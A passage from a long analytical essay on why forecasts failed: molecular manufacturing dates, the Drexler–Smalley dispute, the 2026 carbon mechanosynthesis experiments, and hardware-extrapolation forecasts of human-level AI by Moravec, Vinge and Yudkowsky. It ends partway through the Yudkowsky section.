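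### Smalley's early date

Smalley, who later became the best-known critic of assemblers, gave the earliest assembler date in the poll. In the early 1990s he called himself a fan of Drexler and gave copies of Drexler's books to Rice University's governors. At the time, a microscope tip could push atoms around like a single finger, but nobody could pick one up between two fingers. Smalley told Reason that he next wanted to get two carbon nanotubes to work together like chopsticks, which would be "a great milestone".

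If he meant roughly that by an assembler, 2000 was a good forecast. At the end of 1999, two Harvard researchers reported tweezers made from a pair of nanotubes, but these gripped objects hundreds of nanometres across and could not handle single molecules.

By November 1997 Smalley had stopped giving dates. When Pescovitz asked him, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, how long it would be until nanotechnology took off, he answered that there was "no sensible way of telling right now". He had also begun to argue that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to handle atoms, the objection at the centre of his later dispute with Drexler. Smith (1998), in *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, noted that Smalley and Merkle disagreed about when, and even whether, anyone would have a remote-controlled self-assembling machine. Smalley still expected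 a great deal from nanotechnology in the broad sense. In June 1999 testimony quoted by Zyvex Labs, he told Congress that it would affect people's lives at least as much as microelectronics, medical imaging, computer-aided engineering and man-made polymers combined.

### How the date moved

Supporters kept making forecasts after the first dates had started to fail. In *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*, Phoenix (2002) wrote that nobody could give a sensible timeline for an assembler, but estimated that it would take possibly less than ten years, likely fifteen and almost certainly no more than thirty. For a commercial project, he would "pull a number out of the air" and allow ten years for the supporting technologies to mature, plus five for somebody to make the business case. He knew of no effort under way to build an assembler.

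Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, thought molecular manufacturing could plausibly arrive within one to two decades and reported that most estimates ranged from one to four decades. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that Phoenix had helped to found, was more confident. Treder (2006), in *Predicting the Future*, repeated the Center's view that molecular manufacturing was "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020".

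| Made in | Forecaster | Expected | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit | The rise of nanotechnology | 2001–2011 | 10–20 |
| 1992 | Drexler | Major, large-scale applications | About 2007 | 15 |
| 1993 | Drexler | Molecule-sized computer parts | About 2015 | 22 |
| 1994 | Drexler | Nanotechnology, for planning | 2004–2014 | 10–20 |
| 1995 | Drexler, in *Wired* | Assembler | 2015 | 20 |
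| 2002 | Phoenix | Assembler, "likely" | 2017 | 15 |
| 2004 | Freitas and Merkle | Assembler, "plausible" | 2014–2024 | 10–20 |
| 2006 | Treder | Molecular manufacturing, "likely" | 2015 | 9 |

Forecasts put the assembler one or two decades away in 1991, and still did in 2004. This is a receding date in the sense defined earlier, although the forecasts came from different people. They also predicted different events, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Treder's forecast brought the date closer, but it also failed.

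In about 2018, James Lewis wrote for the Foresight Institute that Drexler's 1994 estimates were about the clearest statement from the institute's first decade. He added that there was "no sign that anyone is close" and wondered whether molecular manufacturing always appears to be about 20 years in the future.

Hanson had already tried a different method in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He guessed that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, and that progress was not speeding up. At a steady pace, the rest would take another 63 years if 30% was done, or 243 years if 10% was. He rounded this to one to three centuries. The percentages are guesses, but the method at least starts from past progress.

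### What existed when the dates came due

In 1989, IBM researchers dragged 35 xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's name, and this gave the early forecasts much of their credibility. It showed that people could put atoms where they wanted them, which some sceptics had doubted. But the atoms only rested on the surface, which was kept close to absolute zero, and they would have drifted away if it had warmed up. Drexler's molecular manufacturing, by contrast, required forming many strong chemical bonds quickly.

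By Smalley's date, 2000, the United States was starting its National Nanotechnology Initiative, for which President George W. Bush requested $710 million for 2003. Most of the money went to materials, chemistry, electronics and medicine at scales up to about 100 nanometres, and very little to assemblers. Around Birge's date, 2005, companies were selling stain-resistant trousers and tennis balls that used nanoscale materials. An essay on Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* page called nanotechnology in this looser sense "largely a marketing gimmick". That is unfair to the better materials and drugs, though they weren't what Drexler had forecast.

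In 2006, the year after Birge's date, Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology published a real advance in building to a plan, called DNA origami. A long strand of DNA serves as a scaffold, and shorter strands staple it together (ASU News, *Hao Yan receives 2020 Foresight Institute Feynman Prize*, 2020). The designer chooses each staple so that its two ends match two distant stretches of the scaffold. When the mixture cools from a high temperature, the staples bind and pull those stretches together, folding the strand into the planned shape. A single test tube can produce billions of copies.

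DNA origami lets designers control structures of about 100 nanometres. The parts assemble through random collisions in water, without a robot arm. The results are soft and usually made of DNA, while Drexler wanted stiff machinery made of something like diamond. DNA origami and protein design, for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, resemble the early, biological steps of Drexler's 1986 plan, but no one has achieved the later steps.

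In 1992, Drexler told Gore that large-scale applications of molecular manufacturing would not be surprising in fifteen years. When those fifteen years were up in 2007, supporters were still proposing how to begin, and Foresight and the research organisation Battelle published a roadmap towards the technology. According to notes from a conversation with Drexler (Open Philanthropy, 2014), the roadmap had little visible impact.

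Drexler had given *Wired* 2015 as the year for the assembler. In January of that year, he was still explaining to Open Philanthropy (2015) what the technology would be able to make. That June, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review for donors, found that academics gave the subject little explicit attention, although DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy were active fields. Brenner's forecast of 2025, the latest date in the assembler column, has also passed. The 2026 experiments that placed carbon at chosen sites are a step towards mechanosynthesis but a long way from a machine that can build another machine.

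### The Feynman Grand Prize

Foresight's $250,000 prize has measurable criteria, which Freitas and Merkle list, so arguments about the word "assembler" don't affect it. A winner must supply at least 32 copies each of a robotic arm and a computing device, and the judges may destroy some of them in testing.

- The robotic arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometres wide and reach any position in a 50-nanometre cube, accurate to 0.1 nanometres, which is less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. It must make at least 1,000 such movements a second for a minute, or 60,000 in a row.
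- The computing device must fit inside a 50-nanometre cube and correctly add any two 8-bit numbers, which makes 65,536 possible pairs. It has to print the answer as a pattern of tiny bumps on a flat surface.

A conventional design for the adder needs 94 logic gates, but the whole adder may cover only 2,500 square nanometres. A memory cell that stores a single bit covers roughly 20,000 square nanometres on the most advanced chips of the mid-2020s.

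In the best-known attempt at a nanoscale arm, researchers at the Technical University of Munich in 2018 made a DNA arm 25 nanometres long and used electric fields to swing it around on a base plate. The arm is small enough for the prize, but it moves only across a flat plate and is far less accurate than the prize requires.

The prize is a useful test because people who believed in the technology wrote the rules, and they required less than they had forecast. Neither device has to copy itself or manufacture anything. A laboratory with an assembler of the kind Drexler expected by 2015 could have used it to make both. Hal (1996), in *Feynman Grand Prize comments*, mentioned hopes of raising the sum to $1 million, but it is still $250,000, and inflation has roughly halved its value. The money alone would never have paid for the research, but a team that could build these devices would have good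 reasons to show them off. Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* page, which already names the 2025 winners of the smaller annual awards, lists the Grand Prize as "yet to be claimed".

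## Why did molecular manufacturing miss its dates?

Nobody built an assembler by any of the forecast dates that have now passed. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that molecular manufacturing is possible but much harder than its supporters thought. It may still be impossible, but experiments in 2025 and 2026 disproved the simplest argument for that. Lack of money accounts for some of the delay, but probably not most of it.

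### Why its supporters thought it inevitable

In *Looking Forward*, the opening chapter of their 1991 book (online at the Foresight Institute), Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit called molecular manufacturing "almost inevitable", partly because researchers could take more than one route to it. Platt's *Nanotech* (*Wired*, 1993) reported that Drexler wanted vigorous work both on microscopes that position molecules and on polymers that fold themselves into molecular machines.

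He also expected each step to pay for the next. In a later chapter of the book, the Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, John Walker of Autodesk warned that a very promising technology may still "lie dormant unless there are significant payoffs along the way". He cited the computer chip as a technology that had paid its way. Drexler also thought the goal was too valuable for people to leave alone. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, a debate opened by Garfinkel (1990), he wrote that in a competitive world "basic human motivations make nanotechnology effectively inevitable".

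These are fair reasons to expect a technology eventually, but poor guides to when it will arrive. Having several routes helps only if they can fail independently. If each of three routes has a 30% chance of succeeding by a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 66%. If all three meet the same obstacle near the end, that chance stays close to 30%. These routes shared an obstacle, because each had to end in stiff machinery that could build more stiff machinery. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, told GiveWell that it was completely unclear how anyone would get from soft biological machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out.

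The pursuit of profit did not necessarily lead companies to molecular manufacturing, because they could make some of the expected products in other ways. Drexler told *Wired* that the first big payoffs would probably be molecular sensors and memory chips holding a terabyte. In 2019 companies began selling terabyte memory cards the size of a fingernail. The cards used flash memory, which manufacturers make with ordinary lithography rather than assemblers.

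Drexler understood this problem. In a 1992 passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he wrote that scientists usually search forwards, choosing the next experiment for its immediate prospects and its chances of funding, while an engineer with a definite goal searches backwards, asking what would have to exist one step before the goal, then one step before that. The argument from rewards relied on forward search. In a 2003 exchange of letters with Smalley, Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing "cannot be achieved by a collection of uncoordinated science projects" (introduced by Baum, 2003, in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). If he was right, ordinary self-interest would not have produced it, and somebody had to decide to coordinate the work.

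People also work toward a valuable goal only if they think they can reach it, and most of the chemists and officials who might have started a molecular manufacturing programme did not think they could.

### The early critics

Simson Garfinkel, a journalist with a chemistry degree from MIT, showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists he respected. Many laughed, and others declined to comment on what they saw as science fiction. Garfinkel mainly objected that Drexler treated atoms like the wooden balls and sticks in a model. Robert Silbey, a chemist at MIT, told him that real molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like the rigid parts in Drexler's drawings. Drexler replied that everything vibrates and machines work anyway. He had calculated the effect of heat on his designs and thought they could tolerate it.

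Garfinkel also raised an early version of the objection that Smalley later made famous. Lone atoms stick to almost anything, so a robot arm could easily pick one up, but releasing it might take more energy than the machine had. Drexler conceded that assemblers would probably not handle single atoms, though he had "sometimes used language that may suggest" that they would. They would instead bring reactive groups of atoms together, using a limited set of tools that arrived on something like a conveyor belt. Garfinkel asked who would load the conveyor belt. He also doubted that a few tools could build a wide range of products, because in living cells nearly every molecular fragment needs its own specially shaped protein.

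Another chemist at MIT, Rick Danheiser, objected that some of the ring-shaped molecules in Drexler's computer parts could not exist. Drexler answered that such rings are unstable mainly because they react with one another in solution, and that they would never meet in a machine. Garfinkel came to think that such arguments could not be won, because if he proved that one arrangement of atoms would fall apart, Drexler could always propose another. That is a reasonable complaint about a theory with no experiments behind it, but a flaw in one design did not show that every design would fail.

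Drexler defended his work by comparing it with that of the British Interplanetary Society, whose members argued in the 1930s that rockets could reach the Moon. They were right, but the first landing came about thirty years later, after governments had funded rocket development during the Second World War and the Cold War. The comparison supports studying a technology before anyone can build it, but it gives no reason to expect that technology soon.

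Platt, who had teased AI enthusiasts about predicted dates that kept slipping, asked in 1993 whether anyone was doing laboratory work on molecular manufacturing. In his *Wired* article, "Engines of Hyperbole?", he reported that the smallest existing control devices were about 1,000 times too big to handle single atoms in three dimensions. Merkle told him that manipulating molecules with the microscopes of the day was "like trying to build a wristwatch with a sharpened stick", but thought there might be real results in twenty years.

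Edward Wolf, who had run the national nanofabrication laboratory at Cornell for ten years, said more bluntly that "we have no idea how to do 3-D assembly". He also said that he had not considered Drexler's work important enough to read, which makes him a poor judge of its details, but he was right that 3-D assembly was the missing capability. Chemists can now make three-dimensional shapes from DNA that folds itself, but nobody can yet build a solid object of any complexity by placing molecular parts one at a time.

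### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, once an admirer of Drexler, set out his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He pictured an assembler that picked up atoms with tiny manipulator arms, and argued that it would run into two problems:

- **Fat fingers.** A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms near the reaction site, which crowd into a space about a nanometre across. An assembler would need many fingers there to control them all. Since the fingers are themselves made of atoms, they would not fit.
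- **Sticky fingers.** The atoms at the fingertips would bond to the atom they were carrying, so the assembler often could not release it in the right place.

In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, Richard Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that a nanobot's fingers would be too fat and too sticky for the job, and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle pointed out that both problems concern mechanosynthesis, which means making bonds by positioning the reacting parts, and have no special connection with self-replication.

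Drexler published an open letter in reply in April 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it that December with three further letters. He first answered that nobody had proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them, and in his designs a machine would move a reactive molecule whose atoms were already bonded to one another, so nothing else had to hold them in place.

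Smalley welcomed this as an admission that picking and placing single atoms was impossible, then turned to the comparison with enzymes. Enzymes work in water, and living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel or copper. He argued that Drexler's machines could make little beyond the materials of biology if they needed water, and would otherwise need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

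Drexler replied that he was describing a factory, not a cell. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, preventing most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the engineer could change the position, the molecules or the neighbouring groups, or make something else. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He thought the reactions that worked reliably this way would make "a very, very short list".

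The argument about water was weak, because manufacturers already made silicon and diamond without it. Drexler wrote in a June 2004 letter, reported in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had heard of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse that argument. The short list was a better objection, since only experiments could show how long it was, and Drexler had calculations but almost no experiments. Nobody GiveWell interviewed in 2015 suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

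### Placing carbon on silicon

Most of the relevant experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle helped conceive the work and co-wrote its main papers.

The company began with the tools. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Huff, Blue and colleagues, 2025) describes attaching small molecules to silicon by three legs, leaving a fourth arm that pointed away from the surface and could become reactive. In a blog post announcing the paper, one of the researchers recalled that the last theoretical papers on this kind of mechanosynthesis had appeared in 2011, and that the few people in the field had filed patents instead after that.

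An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and measures the current that leaks across the gap. The atoms at the needle's end are hard to control, which makes it a poor chemical tool. CBN's method inverts this arrangement: the moving part is a silicon chip with a flat end, and tall molecules stand on the surface opposite. Each molecule serves first as a needle for imaging the chip's flat end and then as a tool for building on it.

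The tool in the main experiments is a small cage of atoms, mostly carbon, with three legs at the bottom and one germanium atom at the top. The germanium holds a pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair so that it does not react too early. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon with it as follows:

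1. They coated the chip with hydrogen, then used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from adjacent rows. This left two silicon atoms ready to form bonds.
2. Away from the building site, they raised the voltage to knock off the iodine and expose the reactive carbon.
3. They lined up the tool with the midpoint between the two silicon atoms and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical movement could drive the reaction.
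4. They brought the chip towards the tool and pulled it back, going 50 picometres closer each time, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each increase they took an image to see whether anything had changed.
5. Eventually the carbon bonded to one of the silicon atoms. Pulling back then broke the bond between the carbon and the germanium, and the carbon pair bent over and attached itself to the second silicon atom.
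6. They moved to a fresh tool molecule, because the old one had given up its carbon.

They could then add another pair beside the first, or press a new pair onto an existing one to make a chain of four carbon atoms. They did all this at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair on silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
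| Extend one of the pairs to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-atom pattern without a mistake. In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the chip instead of leaving carbon behind. The largest pattern was an X of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. The pairs stayed unchanged for days to weeks. Cowie and colleagues identified them by comparing the microscope images with simulated ones.

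The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on preparing the surface. The team used the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating that limits where carbon can attach. The tool left its carbon on the surface in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. Because the results were so mixed, the team could work toward a particular arrangement for only about five operations in a row.

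Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to remove about ten atoms in an L shape, and when one operation left a stray silicon atom behind, they removed that too. A run of 163 successes shows only that the failure rate is probably below 2%.

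### What the experiments settle

CBN's tools can hold carbon, carry it to a chosen site and release it. They do this in a vacuum, without water, enzymes or extra fingers, so Smalley was wrong to treat his two problems as a general barrier. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 essay on a cryonics website, concludes that in these systems fat and sticky fingers "have proved to be design problems". The cryonics movement has an interest in that conclusion, but the results support it. The redesigned tool shows this well, because the chemists decided how sticky to make it. They dealt with wrong products by changing the conditions, as Drexler had said in 2003 that engineers would.

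Smalley's short list has held up better. The demonstrated operations include removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon, attaching a carbon pair to silicon, and attaching one carbon pair to another. *Mechanosynthesis* reports that CBN succeeded in removing hydrogen in 27 of 28 attempts in 2025. Smalley was also right that the chemistry would be subtle. The team calculated that carbon bonds very slightly more strongly to germanium than to silicon (5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts), so the carbon should, if anything, have tended to stay bonded to the tool's germanium. On the prepared surface, however, it nearly always moved to the silicon.

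Freitas and Merkle have kept a list of the steps they think are still needed, the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. Its early benchmarks include removing hydrogen by purely mechanical force, placing a carbon pair, and carrying out two or more reactions at or near the same spot. CBN has done all of these on silicon, though diamond is the list's preferred material. No one has reached the later benchmarks, which include a sizeable three-dimensional structure, many tips working at once, and grippers that pick up finished parts and join them. The carbon in the 2026 experiments lies on a surface in pairs and short chains, and none of it forms a machine part.

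### From one tip to a factory

A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams and contains about 10^22 carbon atoms. A single tip that placed one pair of carbon atoms every second would take about 160 trillion years to build it, more than 11,000 times the age of the universe. CBN's procedure is even slower because the operator needs several microscope images for each pair, and each image typically takes minutes.

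Speeding up the probe tip does not help enough. In his 1992 textbook, *Nanosystems*, Drexler aimed for more than a million operations per second from each device. At a million atoms a second, one device would still need over 300 million years to place the roughly 10^22 atoms in 0.2 grams of carbon.

| Arrangement | Time to place a carat of carbon |
|---|---|
| One tip, two atoms a second | 160 trillion years |
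| One tip, a million atoms a second | 320 million years |
| 10^15 tips, two atoms a second each | 58 days |
| One arm that copies itself, as do its copies | About 3 years |

The last row uses the robot arm that Merkle and Drexler were designing in 1993, which had about four million atoms. At two atoms a second, an arm could place that many in 23 days. If every arm then made another, their number would double every 23 days, and after 51 doublings the arms together would contain a carat's worth of atoms. This estimate is generous, because a real self-copying machine would also need a computer, a power supply and a source of raw material. But it shows why Drexler's supporters relied so heavily on self-copying, which reduces the time from trillions of years to a few.

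A factory would need a huge number of devices from the start. In his textbook, Drexler envisaged assembling a kilogram in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each device placed a million atoms a second, about 5 × 10^15 of them would have to work in parallel. The obvious way to make that many devices is to use machines that make more machines.

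Errors then become a much bigger problem. Building the four-million-atom arm from carbon pairs would take two million operations. For a 50% chance of making no mistakes, the builder would need a failure rate of about one in three million, compared with one in fifteen in the 2026 carbon experiments. CBN can find mistakes by taking an image after each operation, but the imaging makes the process slow. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects that factories will probably have to work without checking each step. Each of CBN's tools also works only once, so placing two carbon atoms uses up a molecule of several dozen atoms.

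The best early criticism of self-copying came from Szabo (1994), a contributor to "Future Forecasts". *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing* begins with Tim May's remark that counting an arm's atoms and estimating how fast it can move is much easier than designing a machine that works correctly through perhaps trillions of physical states on the way from raw molecules to a finished copy. Even a bacterium does not copy itself unaided, since it depends on other organisms for food.

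To copy itself fully, a machine has to make every part it contains, including the parts of the equipment that makes those parts. Szabo warned that the last 1% might be the hardest, because the equipment added to make the missing parts could introduce even more new parts. Diamond-like machinery also offers fewer kinds of components than biology does. There might be no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms that could copy itself in practice. He expected very fast molecular robots that made a certain class of products but could not copy themselves.

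Szabo did not claim to have proved this, and thought software might eventually design machines too complex for a human engineer. But the schedules depended on the step he doubted. If he is right, mechanosynthesis could work and still never produce anything large enough to see. The 2026 papers contain no evidence on this question.

In a 2006 preface to *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that there was "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines", because his later design, the desktop factory, would be simpler and more efficient. He has also argued that such a factory could quickly make more factories. This design avoids the alarming prospect of a swarm, but the first factory would still need quadrillions of working parts, and a factory that makes factories has to solve Szabo's problem on a larger scale.

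### Where the money went

Since 2001 the United States has spent more than $40 billion through its National Nanotechnology Initiative. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the programme's definition of nanotechnology covered research at the atomic, molecular or macromolecular level, so work on coatings, particles, transistors and drugs qualified. Drexler says that many researchers already studying these things found that interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology.

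He believes the organisers deliberately excluded molecular manufacturing because stories of self-copying "nanobots" eating the world had embarrassed them. He says they dismissed the entire subject and took care to "spend not one dime" on anything that might suggest they took it seriously. He was an injured party, but Baum supports part of his account, reporting that Smalley, a leading advocate of the national programme, thought talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Another reason was that funding agencies prefer work that a laboratory can test within a few years, and in 2001 hardly anyone had a molecular manufacturing experiment to propose.

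In 2003 Congress ordered regular reviews of the initiative. According to the National Research Council, the first was to comment on the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. But the committee also gave four pages to Drexler's idea, which it called "site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing".

According to GiveWell's summary of those pages, the committee did not identify specific errors in Drexler's calculations. But it concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems might eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and neither could the best research path. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them with the theory. Drexler called the report a milestone and the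 first informed judgement in twenty years. It was fairer than a Royal Society report that dismissed the machines while citing little more than the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one other paper and one chemist's opinion. If the committee was right about how little could be predicted, nobody had a sound basis for forecasting when molecular manufacturing would arrive.

Underfunding is a reasonable defence of some forecasts. Drexler's fifteen-year forecast, given in answer to Gore, assumed funding on the scale of biotechnology's, which never came. But underfunding doesn't excuse the argument that molecular manufacturing was inevitable, because the rewards along the way and the fear of falling behind were supposed to bring in the money.

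CBN's 2026 carbon experiments give a rough idea of what funding can achieve. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for them, and the paper has 47 authors. The researchers had much better instruments and computers than anyone had in 1992, as well as the theoretical work that Freitas, Merkle and others had done since. Their results are close to the first stage of the plan Drexler gave Eisenhart in 1992, a crude prototype that was supposed to take a few months.

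A large programme in the 1990s might have reached this stage a decade or more earlier. But it would then have faced the same unsolved problems of errors, speed and self-copying, with only fifteen years in the plan to solve them all.

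## How did they date human-level AI and the singularity?

Drexler had to guess how long each stage of an untried research programme would take. Forecasters of human-level AI had firmer evidence, a record of how much computing a dollar had bought since 1900. Nearly every date they gave between 1988 and 1999 for human-level AI or the singularity depends on some version of hardware extrapolation, which extends that record until an affordable machine matches the brain's computing power.

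### Moravec's retina

Moravec came to the method through robot vision. In the 1970s he was a student at Stanford under John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who held that existing computers needed only the right programs. Moravec recalls in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) that his own programs needed hours to match the views from two cameras, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second. He concluded that the computers were much too weak.

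To find out how weak, he compared a part of the nervous system that scientists understood fairly well with programs that did the same job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the calculation:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina updates them about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
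2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion (10^9) instructions a second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the whole brain should therefore take about 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second.
4. The largest supercomputers would get there first, but nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Human-level machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.
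5. The computing that a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that pace the necessary power would reach home computers before 2030.

Moravec read the date off a chart, but the last step is easy to approximate by hand. By his figures, a 1997 personal computer did about 100 million (10^8) instructions a second. Computers needed to become a million times faster to match his estimate for the brain, which takes about 20 doublings. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the date moves by the time it takes for about 6.6 doublings, because 2^6.6 is roughly 100.

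| Computing needed per second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (Moravec 100 times too high) | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
| 10^14 (Moravec's estimate) | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 10^16 (Moravec 100 times too low) | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |

An error of that size moves the date by only seven to thirteen years. The method is much more sensitive to the doubling time. Doubling it from 12 months to 24 delays Moravec's own estimate by 20 years, and his estimate also depended on the trend continuing for decades after he wrote.

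Errors of about this size were quite possible. The journal published a debate alongside the article, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which Hanson (1998) opened. In it, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned whether the retina was typical of the brain. He counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10^16 operations a second. He also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and took this to mean that Moravec's figure was too low. By that ratio, however, Moravec's figure would be 10 to 100 times too high. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, since evolution could build two small neurons as easily as one large one.

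Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue did the equivalent of three trillion instructions a second when it beat Kasparov, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check gives his estimate little support.

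### When the hardware arrives, and when the mind does

Moravec's best-known dates are for sufficiently powerful computers, and he usually gave later dates for machines that think like people. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he described four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade. Robots with a reptile's abilities would appear in 2000–2010, followed by robots comparable to simple mammals and then to primates. The fourth generation, in 2030–2040, would reason and have "the general competence of human beings". In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

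Moravec was inconsistent about when human-level AI would arrive. In April 1998 he told a commenter on his article that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020". The preface to his next book, dated a month later, put humanlike competence in a $1,000 computer forty years away, or about 2038. His forecasts span thirty years in all, so whether he appears right or wrong depends on which date is chosen.

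Moravec's forecasts also changed over time, as he admitted. His 1970s essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that the gap between computers and brains could close within ten years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) and the 1998 preface explain how his forecasts changed after that.

| Forecast made | Brain estimate, operations per second | Machine | Expected |
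|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10^12 | Millions of linked microprocessors, costing billions of dollars | 1988 at the earliest |
| About 1980 | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A personal computer | About 2028 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2038 |

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Moravec later remembered the personal computer's price as $10,000. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold in twenty years, which accounts for roughly ten of the fifty years by which the date slipped. Most of the rest came from giving up on a crash programme and waiting for cheap machines.

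In an exchange preserved in an October 1997 message by Michael Lorrey, the Extropian Hal Finney complained that the singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years away, and asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky, who had lent out his books, replied from memory that in about 1980 Moravec had calculated that human-equivalent AI would arrive in 2035. By Moravec's own account, he then expected it closer to 2000, so the example supports Finney's complaint.

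### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge opened his 1993 essay, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." That sentence alone sets a deadline of 2023 for having the means. Later in the essay, he predicted that people would create such an intelligence within thirty years, then replaced that figure with his window of 2005 to 2030, which better states his view.

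He forecast intelligence greater than a human's, which is harder to achieve than human-level AI. He expected it to follow human-level AI quickly, and "the human era" to end shortly after that.

The window closely matches computer scientists' hardware estimates at the time. At a workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain, which implied a date between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people assumed, and that the gap might be as large as a factor of 10^10. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or 50 years at 18 months each.

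Vinge expected writing the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so thinking machines would come only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain. That delay is hard to reconcile with his window, which ended in 2030. If hardware matched the brain near the end of the workshop's range, no time would be left before 2030 for the false starts.

Unlike most of the others, he described what failure would look like. If the brain was far more powerful than he thought, or machines could not think at all, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Nothing would ever "wake up", but people would have excellent equipment and regard the period as a golden age.

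### Yudkowsky's series

Yudkowsky was 17 when he published "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in 1996. He starts from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years and asks what happens once AI does the research. In the opening lines, quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), he restates the rule as a doubling every two years of work, and then every two *subjective* years. A subjective year is the amount of thinking a human researcher does in a year, so a machine running at twice human speed completes one in six months.

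Suppose that machines reach human ability and take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After *n* doublings, the time elapsed is 4 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) years. The tenth doubling, which makes the machines 1,024 times as fast as at the start, comes about a day and a half before the four years are up. The infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into that day and a half. The machines' speed therefore becomes infinite at the four-year mark, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

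The sum is finite only under some strong assumptions:

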